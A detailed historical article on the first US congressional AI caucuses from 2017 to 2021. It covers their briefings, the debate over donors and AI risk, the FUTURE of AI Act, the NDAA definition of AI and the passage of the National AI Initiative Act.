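# The first congressional AI caucuses, 2017 to 2020

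## The House AI Caucus: launch and first briefings, 2017 to 2018

The House AI Caucus (formally the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus) is an informal group of members of the US House of Representatives who want Congress to understand artificial intelligence (AI) better. John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, and Pete Olson, a Republican from Texas, launched it in May 2017, and it started with briefings and interviews. Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman formed a Senate counterpart in March 2019. Members of the two groups wrote some of the earliest congressional bills devoted to AI, parts of which later became law.

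### What a caucus may and may not do

A caucus here means an informal group of members of Congress with a shared interest, though the word has other meanings, including the official organization of each party's members. Eckman (2023), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, counted 820 such groups in the Congress of 2021 and 2022, up from five in the Congress of 1971 and 1972. A House group can register with the Committee on House Administration, and must register again in every two-year Congress to stay on the list.

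Once a caucus registers, its members may have their own office staff help with its work and may use official resources to publicize it, and the caucus can ask for access to internal House mail. It gets no budget or office and has no legal identity of its own. Neither the caucus nor its members may accept money, goods or services from private donors to support it. It cannot hold formal hearings or amend bills, but it can bring members together, draw attention to a subject and invite outsiders to give briefings. It can also take up issues that are split among several committees, an advantage that Eckman mentions and that suits AI rather well.

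Committees do the formal work of Congress. On subjects within its jurisdiction, a committee can call witnesses, publish their testimony and rewrite a bill before the whole chamber votes. A Senate subcommittee's hearing on machine learning on December 12, 2017, produced an official printed volume, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). Caucus briefings produce no such volume, and what people said at the early ones survives, if at all, in press reports, press releases and tweets. In early 2018 the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus used its Twitter feed to advertise a House Oversight subcommittee's hearing on the government's use of AI.

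An authorization is a law that permits a programme and sets a ceiling on its cost, but it provides no money. The money comes from a second kind of law, an appropriation, and Congress may provide less than the ceiling or nothing. Most bills never become law of either kind. Sponsors of a small bill therefore often try to attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as a yearly spending bill or the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy each year. Caucus members can try any of these routes as individual legislators, and they have a better chance if they sit on the right committee.

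The executive branch had taken up AI first. In October 2016 the Obama White House published a survey of AI and public policy and a plan for federally funded research, and in December it added a report on automation and the economy. *Policymakers Focusing in on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an alert from the law firm Akin Gump, still used the 2016 reports as its starting point.

### The launch, and the claim about 2015

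The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus' home page, *Our Mission*, dates the launch release May 24, 2017. The caucus's release, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, set out the goals of informing policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI and ensuring that rapid innovation in the field "benefits Americans as fully as possible". The second goal goes a little beyond neutral education, since it takes rapid innovation as given.

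The release listed seven members. Besides Delaney and Olson, they were Jared Polis of Colorado, Derek Kilmer of Washington, Anna Eshoo of California, André Carson of Indiana and Debbie Dingell of Michigan. The leadership was bipartisan, but Olson was the only Republican member.

Delaney, who had run a publicly traded company before entering Congress, talked about AI much as a businessman would, comparing it to the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor. He said in the release that "step one" was to hear from people at the cutting edge and from experts modelling the economic changes. In the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus's *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, Olson later gave the group's motto as "Educate then Legislate".

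Although the release announces the launch of the caucus, it ends by stating that Delaney "first founded" it in 2015. Official records partly support this. The Committee on House Administration's *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2015), a register updated on June 30 of that year, lists a Congressional Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus with Delaney as its only chair and one of his aides as the contact. The entry is unchanged in the committee's *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2016), updated on May 9. A new Congress began in January 2017, and the committee's *115th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2017), from February 3, lists no AI caucus, presumably because Delaney had not yet registered it again.

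So the caucus was registered in 2015, but no briefing or public statement from those two years has come to light. Delaney may not have been the only member, since the registers name only officers and leave each caucus to keep its own membership list. The May 2017 launch looks like a relaunch, this time with a Republican co-chair and a calendar of events.

### The briefings

IBM hosted the first public briefing on June 28, 2017. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* describes it as the inaugural one, but Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* reports that the caucus had already met with Amazon and Google. David Kenny, the senior vice president in charge of Watson, attended for IBM. Watson was the question-answering system that had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM was now selling it to hospitals and other businesses.

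No account survives of what Kenny told the members, but his message is clear enough from an open letter he wrote to Congress. *IBM Watson SVP to Congress*, in Becker's Hospital Review, dates the letter to June 27, the day before. Kenny disagreed with "fearful prophets" who expected mass unemployment or an AI "overlord". He wrote that the real disaster would be to abandon or inhibit the technology before it reached its potential, because people are already harmed by what they do not know, for instance when a doctor cannot diagnose a patient. He wanted schools to emphasize skills over degrees. He also wrote that people have a right to ask how a system arrived at its suggestions, and that the industry has a responsibility to answer.

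Kenny and Delaney spoke to reporters the same day with Dean Garfield, president of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook and Apple. The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy* reported that all three spoke favorably of AI's future and dismissed fears of widespread job losses. Garfield offered ITI's help in educating Congress. Delaney said the caucus would begin by educating members and that it was too early to consider many legislative options.

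On October 3, 2017, the caucus streamed an online discussion on Facebook Live. The speakers were Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sebastian Thrun, who founded the Google X laboratory and had taught computer science at Stanford. Of the events on record, this one leaned furthest toward academic expertise. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus' *Videos* page lists the date and the two speakers but has no summary of the conversation.

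ACT, a trade association for app developers, hosted a panel on health care called "Advancing American Healthcare using Artificial Intelligence", and Olson gave the opening remarks. The evidence for the panel is two undated posts on the Twitter feed of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. Their position among the other posts suggests a date some time after April 2018. They do not include a full list of speakers or the panel's conclusions.

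There were other meetings. Delaney wrote in the summer of 2017 that specialists and policymakers from Europe and the United States had briefed the caucus that year, but he did not name them. He also mentioned more than one event organized by IBM.

Several better documented occasions were press events with the co-chairs as guests. NPR interviewed both in October 2017. In April 2018 they joined a Politico panel on AI, work and education, and Delaney spoke at a later Politico event on AI. In December 2018 Axios (2018) had Delaney, Olson and Dingell on stage in Washington. These appearances are good evidence of what the co-chairs thought, but poor evidence that other members of Congress learned anything, since the audience was the press and the public.

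No attendance record survives for the 2017 and 2018 briefings. The one available figure dates from after Delaney had left the House, when Olson's new co-chair, the California Democrat Jerry McNerney, said in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs* that meetings averaged around 15 members of Congress, with staff often packed in "shoulder to shoulder". He added that caucus meetings are usually thinly attended. His figure is an estimate for his own caucus, and it is weak evidence of attendance in the first two years.

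### What the co-chairs thought about jobs, algorithms and cars

In coverage of the June briefing, Delaney told The Hill's reporter that the notion of a future without jobs "is not well founded", but Nextgov reported the same day that he warned AI would be "negative for a bunch of people" unless the government acted. His repeated comparison with globalization explains how he held both views. He said globalization had been a net gain for the country but a loss for some people, and that the government should have known who would lose and done more for them. He called that a failure of public policy and wanted to avoid repeating it with automation.

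His policy proposals were fairly conventional. In *Time to get smart on artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece in The Hill that summer, he called for making it easier to start a business, spending more on research and infrastructure, letting workers carry job benefits from one employer to the next, and adapting the safety net to a different labor market. He conceded that automation had already cut manufacturing jobs, "in some cases to devastating effect". In October he told NPR (2017) that innovation had always created more jobs than it had taken away. He was arguing from precedent, which doesn't settle how long displaced workers wait for new jobs or whether they get them.

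Delaney was noncommittal about a "robot tax", a levy on automation meant to slow the replacement of workers or to pay for its effects. He told reporters in June that anyone who expects a lot of disruption and wants government to manage it will "need to find some revenues to pay for that". In the short term, he thought it more realistic to support wages for work that society needs but the market pays poorly. In the letter, by contrast, Kenny urged Congress to "abandon any notion of taxing automation" and counted a universal basic income, a guaranteed payment to every citizen, among the "short term cop-outs".

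Delaney came closest to favoring regulation on the transparency of algorithms, meaning whether outsiders can find out how a system reached its decision. He said in June 2017 that Congress would need to consider legislation if the industry did too little. Kenny agreed on the principle, saying that AI "cannot be a blackbox", and claimed that Watson could always show how it had reached an inference.

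In April 2018, Delaney and Olson called on Facebook to explain how it planned to use AI and what it was doing about bias and users' privacy. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had repeatedly told Congress that AI would help the company deal with fake news, hate speech and terrorist propaganda. The caucus could not compel the company to answer.

In the NPR interview, Olson talked about self-driving cars. The interviewer, Robert Siegel, asked who pays when one causes an accident. Olson replied that education would solve the problem. He said the cars would kill far fewer people than human drivers do, lawsuits would settle the occasional mistake, and elderly and disabled people would regain their mobility. He may well be right about safety, but his answer in effect left the courts to decide whether the owner, the carmaker or the software company should be liable.

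### The reply to Elon Musk

In July 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told the National Governors Association that AI "is a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He argued that governments normally regulate after something has gone wrong, and that with AI this would be too late.

Delaney's opinion piece was partly a reply to Musk. He did not share Musk's assessment, but he took the statement as a challenge to lawmakers to start examining AI seriously. He worried that a Congress that knew little about AI might pass laws that were irrelevant at best and extreme at worst. He asked readers to imagine that an earlier generation had held back the telephone or the personal computer. Whereas Musk feared that regulation would come too late, Delaney warned against rushing into new programmes or regulations before lawmakers understood what they were regulating.

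In the October NPR interview, Olson said that Musk was playing on people's fear of change. He said AI taking over the world "won't happen", because these are machines that become "sort of intelligent" by learning from what they have done. Olson was describing the technology of 2017 and gave no reason why later systems should have the same limits. Delaney had a better argument. He granted that one could imagine armed drones killing 10,000 people in half a minute, but said there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" before then, through programming, transparency and rules that government and industry made together.

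Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of a Cambridge research center on existential risk, had made the case against this in Gizmodo at the end of June, in response to Kenny's letter. Tallinn said Kenny's assurance that critical decisions would still require human judgment would prove true if things went well, but only after hard work on making increasingly autonomous systems stop and hand control back. The same objection applies to Delaney's thousand opportunities, which help only if people notice the problem in time and can still stop the system. The people worried about AI doubted that these conditions would hold.

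Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disputed the idea that talking about AI's risks holds the technology back. He said that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns and designs failsafe systems helps the industry, and that Chernobyl damaged nuclear power far more than any warning did. He also pointed out that the "fearful prophets" included Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who warned about the dangers of machines, and several Nobel laureates in economics, who warned about the effect on jobs.

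Gizmodo also quoted Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova who also worked at IBM and defended Kenny's position. Rossi said that uninformed people were raising unfounded fears, and that restrictive rules based on those fears would stifle responsible innovation. Delaney had a similar concern. How much weight it deserves depends on whether the fears are unfounded, and neither Rossi's remarks nor the co-chairs' interviews contain much argument about that.

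Delaney's argument about Congress was stronger. He was right that most members knew little about AI, and they could as easily have written a bad safety law as a bad economic one. But the caucus could have briefed them on Russell's and Tallinn's concerns along with everything else, and no surviving record of its events in these two years shows a speaker doing so.

### Industry as teacher and donor

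That gap leads to the most common complaint about the early caucus, that the companies selling AI were also the ones explaining it to Congress. IBM hosted the first briefing, ITI offered its services, and ACT ran the health care panel. Amazon and Google had their own meetings, and one of the two speakers in October had founded a Google laboratory. Futurism's *IBM is Challenging Congress’s Apocalyptic Perceptions of AI* treated IBM's part in the June events as lobbying. The known list is incomplete, and Saria and the unnamed European policymakers are exceptions, but it leans clearly toward industry. The way caucuses are set up probably explains part of this. A caucus with no budget or staff of its own depends on people who will come at their own expense, and companies can afford to. Eckman's guide lists undue attention to special interests among the standard criticisms of caucuses.

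The teaching may have had an effect. In his opinion piece, Delaney told readers to think less about the Terminator and more about "powerful cognitive computing" that finds cancer treatments and makes oil rigs safer. "Cognitive computing" was IBM's term for Watson, but this is weak evidence because he may have picked up the phrase elsewhere.

On March 8, 2018, Cheryl Chumley, an opinion columnist at The Washington Times (2018), made a sharper accusation. She wrote that caucus members were well placed to push policy "that fills their own pockets", and cited campaign finance figures from the website OpenSecrets.

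| Caucus member | Donor | Amount | Period | Link to AI, according to the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Foundry Group | $73,250 | 2007–2018 | Invested in a travel app and a music startup that use AI |
| Polis | Secure World Foundation | $5,400 | 2017–2018 | Works on rules for outer space |
| Polis | Alphabet | $2,700 | 2017–2018 | Parent company of Google |
| Kilmer | Microsoft | $19,200 | 2017–2018 | Develops AI |
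| Kilmer | Boeing | $10,500 | 2017–2018 | Presented AI plans at an aviation event |
| Dingell | Boeing | $15,200 | 2017–2018 | As above |
| Delaney | JPMorgan Chase | $70,600 | 2011–2018 | Uses AI in banking and trading |

The figures are weak evidence for the accusation. They are campaign contributions, which members may not spend on themselves, and the column gives no evidence about anyone's private investments. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so these totals combine gifts from employees and from companies' political committees. The two largest sums cover many years, most of them before the 2017 launch. Several of the links to AI are weak, and the one involving the Secure World Foundation is almost nonexistent. Alphabet, perhaps the most relevant donor listed, accounts for the smallest amount, equal to what one person could then give a candidate for one election.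 Microsoft and Boeing are also among the largest employers in Kilmer's home state, which would explain their interest in him even without the caucus.

The column's biggest omission is a comparison with members outside the caucus. If they received similar sums from the same companies, we can learn nothing about AI from the donations. The column also gives no figures for Olson, the co-chair, or for Eshoo, the obvious member to check because her district included part of Silicon Valley. Chumley did not identify any vote, clause in a bill or public position that a member changed. The nearest thing to a test is the robot tax. IBM had asked Congress in writing to drop the idea, but on the day of IBM's own briefing, Delaney declined to rule it out.

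## The FUTURE of AI Act and the call for a national strategy, 2017 to 2018

On December 12, 2017, about seven months after the caucus's launch, Delaney introduced H.R. 4625 in the House, with Olson and five Democrats as the first cosponsors. Maria Cantwell of Washington introduced a companion bill, S. 2217, in the Senate that day with Todd Young of Indiana and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, according to the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017). Young was the only Republican of the three. Aaron Gin, who compared the two bills for the blog Patent Docs, called them identical.

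The official text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2017). The sponsors called it the FUTURE of AI Act, after the initials in the title.

### A committee with no power to regulate

The bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a federal advisory committee, a panel that advises an agency but cannot make rules and usually includes outside experts. It contained no rules for companies, no penalties and no new money. The committee would have had 540 days to report to the Secretary and Congress, and the Secretary another 90 days to add recommendations. Even if Congress had passed the bill immediately, the report might not have arrived before the middle of 2019.

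The bill proposed a committee that might suggest a plan for AI, but contained no plan itself. Some descriptions overstated it. Weaver (2018), in *America's First AI Legislation*, wrote that it would be the first US law aimed at a comprehensive plan to promote and govern AI. The sponsors' joint release, Sen. Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), said the bill made the Commerce Department responsible for leading government policy on AI, though the text gives the department no such role.

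The committee's 19 voting members were to be five academics or researchers, six people from industry, six from civil society and two from labor organizations. At least one of the industry members had to come from a small business, and at least two of the civil society members had to come from groups that advocate for civil liberties or civil rights. Eight federal bodies, including the Department of Labor and the Federal Trade Commission but not the Defense Department, would send nonvoting members.

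On paper, this group was much better balanced than the one that had been briefing the caucus, since industry held fewer than a third of the votes. The funding clause was less careful, because it made the committee use the Commerce Department's existing budget but let it accept private donations for up to half of what it spent. A committee short of money would have been tempted to ask for donations from the companies it was studying.

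### Artificial general intelligence in the bill

The bill defined narrow AI as a system for a specific application, such as playing strategic games, translating languages, driving a car or recognizing images. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a notional future artificial intelligence system" whose apparently intelligent behavior is "at least as advanced as a person" across cognitive, emotional and social behavior. This definition depends only on behavior, so a system could qualify whether or not it really thinks or feels. But it would have to match a person in all three areas, so a system that outdid every scientist but handled people badly would not qualify.

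The committee was to advise the Secretary on both kinds of AI, including machines as capable as people, but its 13 study topics did not include whether people could keep control of such machines. Four topics were about the economy: the climate for investment, the effects on growth and competitiveness, jobs, and how to spread the gains across social classes. Two were about whether the law was keeping up with the technology and how to modernize laws, and two covered the government's own use of AI. Bias, ethical standards, privacy and consultation with outside groups got one each. The last covered anything else the committee thought appropriate.

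A separate list of ten subjects for advice also includes ethics training for technologists, rural communities and legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law. The closest reference to safety in either list is the phrase "potential harmful outcomes", which appears in the topic on bias. Neither list mentions loss of control or catastrophe. The catch-all would have let a member raise the concerns that Russell and Tallinn had voiced that summer, but the committee would not have had to consider them.

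The sponsors may have thought AGI was too remote. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) reported that experts generally agreed it was many decades away. That would explain why the topics all concern the near term, but not why the sponsors included AGI at all.

### The five-part definition of AI

The bill's definition of AI outlasted the rest of the bill. In August 2018, Congress enacted a very similar definition in section 238(g) of the NDAA for 2019, part of a section that required the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI. *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Dalton's entry in a 2026 Aspen Digital collection of AI definitions, reprints the enacted wording.

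| Element | FUTURE of AI Act, December 2017 | Section 238(g), August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and learning | Systems that work in "varying and unpredictable circumstances" without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience | The same, except that the learning happens "when exposed to data sets" |
| Human-like tasks | A remark within the first part about tasks that such systems "may solve" | A part of its own, sufficient by itself |
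| Likeness to humans | Two parts, one for systems that think like humans and one for systems that act like them, for instance by passing the Turing test | One part, for systems "designed to think or act like a human", with no Turing test |
| Techniques | Machine learning and other methods that "seek to approximate some cognitive task" | Almost the same, with "designed to approximate" |
| Rational action | Software agents and robots that achieve goals by perceiving, planning, learning and so on | Almost the same, for systems "designed to act rationally" |
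| AGI and narrow AI | Defined separately | Not defined |

The drafters also dropped a sentence stating that the more human-like a system is at its tasks, the more it can be said to use AI. They added the word "designed" to three of the five parts, which gives the builder's intent more weight than the system's actual behavior.

The overlap in headings is weak evidence because the scheme, which covers thinking or acting like a human and thinking or acting rationally, comes from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Representative Darren Soto's AI JOBS Act of January 2018 used it too. The opening words about unpredictable circumstances and human oversight are better evidence because they are distinctive and absent from Soto's bill, and two drafters are unlikely to have arrived at them independently.

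The revised definition predates the defense act. It appears, with trivial differences, in Representative Elise Stefanik's bill of March 20, 2018, which Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) reproduces, and in the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), a bill of May 9. The texts do not show who had rewritten the definition by March, or whether that person worked from Delaney's bill or from an earlier draft that was the source of both versions.

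The Congressional Research Service's April 2018 report quoted the definition of AI in Delaney's bill because there was no official one. The January 2019 update used the definition in section 238 instead, but added that the government as a whole still had no official definition and that the defense secretary was due to produce one by August.

The definition of AI in section 238(g) formally applies only to section 238, but later laws can adopt it by citation. The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act*, a 2022 law on teaching federal purchasing staff about AI, uses this definition, but the national AI initiative that Congress created at the end of 2020 has a separate set of definitions in the U.S. Code. Section 238 was still in use in June 2026, when a House member proposed rewriting parts of it in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print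 119–33*.

Dalton finds the definition too broad. It could cover ordinary automation or basic statistical models, and it includes no test for how much human oversight is "significant". He thinks the breadth suited the Pentagon, which wanted to coordinate and fund many kinds of work, but is a problem when regulators need a clear boundary. The vagueness would have done little harm in Delaney's bill, because the bill set no rules to comply with and the committee could revise the wording.

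### The case for a national strategy

The co-chairs used the news about Facebook to promote their bill. On April 11, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The committee's transcript, *Facebook* (2018), lists Olson among the members present. Two days later, the co-chairs issued their statement on Facebook, which ended by urging colleagues to support the FUTURE of AI Act.

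The connection was weak. The bill would have let the advisory committee hold hearings but not compel anyone to attend, so the advisory committee could not have forced Facebook to answer either. Zuckerberg had just testified before Olson's own committee.

Delaney made a fuller case in a WIRED article that spring. In March, France had published a 147-page strategy by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, and it planned to spend 1.5 billion euros on AI research over five years. The European Commission had called for more investment, and China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the United States had no plan. Delaney wanted more public money for research, preparation for workers, and rules of conduct on bias and privacy. He warned that without a strategy and public investment, a few companies might come to control "the most elemental science of the future".

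Delaney did not try to show that other countries' plans work, and their existence is not evidence that they do. He also weakened his own argument from competition. In Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*, he agreed that the country was "a little late" but added "I think we'll be fine", because American companies were so strong. His argument about workers is more convincing. Strong companies might well keep the country ahead, but they would not retrain the people whose jobs disappeared, which he thought the government had failed to do in response to globalization.

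The White House disagreed with Delaney about timing. Defense One's *U.S. Needs a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, Lawmakers and Experts Say*, a report on a Politico panel in July 2018, said the Trump administration was largely hands-off because it believed that it was too early for the government to get involved and that oversight could stifle the industry. Delaney replied that AI was already affecting people's lives and that "the toothpaste is already out of the tube". He compared the challenge from China to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that had pushed the United States into a long-term space programme.

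They agreed on more than this exchange suggests. The administration had already made AI a research priority in its budget and had set up a committee in May to coordinate the work. Delaney had warned against hasty regulation the year before. They disagreed about whether the government needed a plan that also covered jobs and ethics. That idea had some sympathy even inside the administration. Walter Copan, who ran the National Institute of Standards and Technology, told the panel's audience that a strategy could set ethical standards and identify areas where AI should not be used. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, a month after Delaney had left Congress.

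### Why the bill died and a defense commission did not

The House had sent the bill to six committees: Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology; Education and the Workforce; Foreign Affairs; Judiciary; and Oversight and Government Reform. ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists only two later steps, both referrals to subcommittees, the last on May 22, 2018. By then the bill had eight cosponsors, two of them Republicans. ProPublica lists no action on the Senate bill after the day it was introduced. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

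No committee explained why the bill did not advance. Any of the six could have stalled it, and Delaney belonged to the minority party. But Olson was in the majority and sat on the lead committee, and the bill still had no recorded hearing.

Stefanik's bill to create a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence faced a similar obstacle, since the House referred it to five committees. The bill never had to get through them, because Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the NDAA less than five months after she proposed it. Stefanik chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats, as FedScoop noted when she introduced the bill, and the Armed Services Committee writes the House version of the NDAA. Using a must-pass bill seems to have made the difference, though the subject also helped. At a House hearing later that year, the Armed Services Committee presented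 its AI provisions as a response to China.

The commission was also a federal advisory committee, and much of its agenda would have suited Delaney's panel: competitiveness, research investment, workforce training, ethics and data sharing. But the NSCAI's *Final Report* describes the commission's task as advancing AI to meet the country's "national security and defense needs", and its summary of the mandate does not mention privacy or bias, two of the four priorities in Delaney's bill. Stefanik's bill called for 11 members, chosen by the defense secretary and the leaders of the Armed Services committees. The Senate version, by Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto, called for 15 members, a wider set of appointing officials and a mandate that included displaced workers. Neither bill reserved seats for labor or civil society, which would have held eight of the 19 votes on Delaney's committee.

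The enacted commission had 15 members. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) described them as coming from the technology and defense sectors, under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former Pentagon official. The commission's remit on risk was in one way broader than the FUTURE of AI Act's, since it covered the dangers of military AI. Stefanik's bill had specifically mentioned escalation, but the concern was war between countries rather than people losing control of the systems.

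C4ISRNET answered the question in its headline with "probably not", but the commission did have some effect. It began reporting in July 2019, and Congress put several of its recommendations into the NDAA for 2021. Its final report, in 2021, concentrated on China and called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Delaney's committee, with no budget of its own, would have struggled to get as much attention.

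### Delaney's departure

Delaney had given up his House seat to run for president. He and Olson made their last joint appearance at the Axios event in December 2018. That day, Olson thanked him in a release from the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus for two years of staying true to the motto "Educate then Legislate". The co-chairs had made little progress on legislation, and their own bill lapsed a few weeks later. Jerry McNerney, who had a doctorate in mathematics and would soon sponsor the AI in Government Act in the House, replaced Delaney as co-chair.

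Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, later led the group with McNerney, according to the Congressional AI Caucus. McNerney was still co-chair when he gave the exit interview in Roll Call's *Congress is about to lose its science guy* (2022). In July 2026 the caucus's website listed four chairs: Democrats Donald Beyer and Doris Matsui, and Republicans Michael McCaul and Jay Obernolte.

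## The Senate AI Caucus and the national AI initiative, 2019 to 2021

Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on March 12, 2019, that the Senate was getting its own AI caucus. The caucus formally launched on March 13, when Heinrich's office published *Heinrich Announces Launch Of Artificial Intelligence Caucus In The U.S. Senate* (2019). Heinrich founded it with Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio. MeriTalk's *Senators Launch Bipartisan AI Caucus* names four other members: Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Gary Peters of Michigan, and Republicans Cory Gardner of Colorado and Joni Ernst of Iowa. That made three from each party, whereas the House caucus had started with six Democrats and one Republican.

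A month earlier, on February 11, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 13859* (White House, 2019), which launched the American AI Initiative. The order directed federal agencies to prioritize AI research and to open more government data and computing power to researchers. It provided no new money, and the administration's position was that Congress would have to provide any, according to the Associated Press (2019). In *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*, Cornillie quoted the head of a Texas AI company, who asked, "What exactly is the strategy?"

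### What the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act proposed

Heinrich, Portman and Schatz introduced S. 1558, the *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (U.S. Congress, 2019), on May 21, 2019. It reused the five-part definition of AI from the 2018 defense act almost word for word. Like Delaney's bill, it put no obligations on companies, but it directed agencies to start work, while his called for a committee to advise on what the work should be.

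The bill would have created three bodies. A coordination office under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), funded by other agencies, would answer inquiries and handle paperwork. An interagency committee with nine named members, including the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health, would write a five-year plan within a year. An advisory committee would assess the initiative's progress. Industry could hold up to half of the advisory committee's seats, a larger share than in Delaney's bill.

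Most of the work fell to three agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, would develop standards and benchmarks for AI and consult the public about them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, would fund work on bias, accountability and ethics. It would also create up to five research and education centers, including at least one focused on bringing AI into schools and at least one at a college that serves minority students.

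The Energy Department would run a research program and share its computers with outside scientists, and it could fund up to five centers of its own. At least one had to go to a national security laboratory, the kind that designs nuclear weapons. Two of the three such laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, are based in Heinrich's state.

The sponsors put the cost at $2.2 billion, which follows from the figures in the text:

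- NIST would get $40 million a year for five years, or $0.2 billion.
- Five NSF centers at $20 million each would cost $100 million a year, or $0.5 billion over five years.
- The Energy Department would get $300 million a year for five years, or $1.5 billion.

The bill would only have authorized this spending, which Heinrich's office called a "federal investment". Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately. The NSF share was a maximum, since the foundation could have opened fewer than five centers. About two-thirds of the total would have gone to the Department of Energy.

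S. 1558 gave more attention to the future of AI than most proposals of its time. It would have directed NSF to fund research on "qualitative and quantitative forecasting of future capabilities and applications", and it made forecasting part of the advisory committee's job. By contrast, Olson had simply assured a radio audience two years earlier that AI would not take over the world. The bill mentioned safety only once, in a clause on supporting "metrics to assess safety, security, and reliability".

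### How the initiative became law

S. 1558 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 records no action after that. Heinrich then filed the whole text as an amendment to the fiscal 2020 defense bill (NDAA), according to his office's *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*. He argued that China was already using AI to oppress the Uighurs and that such uses would spread if the United States left AI to others.

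The final act did not include the amendment. Caucus members settled for smaller items, including an order for a briefing on explainable AI, meaning systems whose reasoning a user can follow. Scioto Post's *Senate Passes Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reported on the order.

The version that succeeded came from the House. The GrAITR Act, a House bill with similar aims, was introduced six weeks before S. 1558, as LegiScan's *US SB1558* shows. The American Institute of Physics compared the 2019 House and Senate proposals in *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* and found that both had an interagency initiative, a coordination office, an outside advisory committee and five years of recommended funding.

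On March 12, 2020, the leaders of the House Science Committee, Democrat Eddie Bernice Johnson and Republican Frank Lucas, introduced H.R. 6216, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. Both co-chairs of the House AI Caucus, McNerney and Olson, were among its six original sponsors.

Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, brought the proposal into the defense bill. She offered an amendment based on H.R. 6216 when the House Armed Services Committee considered the fiscal 2021 NDAA, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020). The amendment was part of the Armed Services Committee's *En Bloc #1* (2020), a package that also included recommendations from the national security commission. Committees generally use such packages for uncontroversial amendments. By July 20, the House's bill had a Division E for the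 AI initiative, according to the Congressional Record (2020).

The House approved the final text 335 to 78 on December 8, and the Senate approved it 84 to 13 on December 11, according to CSET (2020), a Georgetown University research center on security and technology. The House also adopted a resolution on December 8 on the principles of a national AI strategy. Delaney had asked for a strategy in 2018, but the resolution was not binding.

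Trump vetoed the defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 on December 28, and the Senate by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day (Inside Global Tech, *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI*, 2021). The override wrote into law much of what Trump had ordered in 2019, which a successor could otherwise have revoked.

### The bill and the law compared

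Division E, or U.S. Congress' *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), kept the three bodies of S. 1558 and changed a good deal else.

| | S. 1558, May 2019 | Division E, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Coordination office under OSTP | Initiative office under OSTP, with similar duties |
| Interagency committee | Nine named members and four fixed co-chairs; first plan within one year | OSTP and the agencies settle membership; OSTP shares the chair with one agency at a time; first plan within two years |
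| Advisory committee | NSF appoints; industry at most half; reports every four years | Commerce Secretary appoints; no limit on industry; first report within one year, then at least every three years |
| NIST, five years | $200 million | $391 million |
| NSF, five years | Up to $500 million, for centers | $4,796 million, for AI research and education generally |
| Energy Department, five years | $1,500 million | $1,150 million |
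| Weather and ocean agency (NOAA) | Nothing | $10 million, for one year |
| Total authorized | $2.2 billion | About $6.35 billion |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

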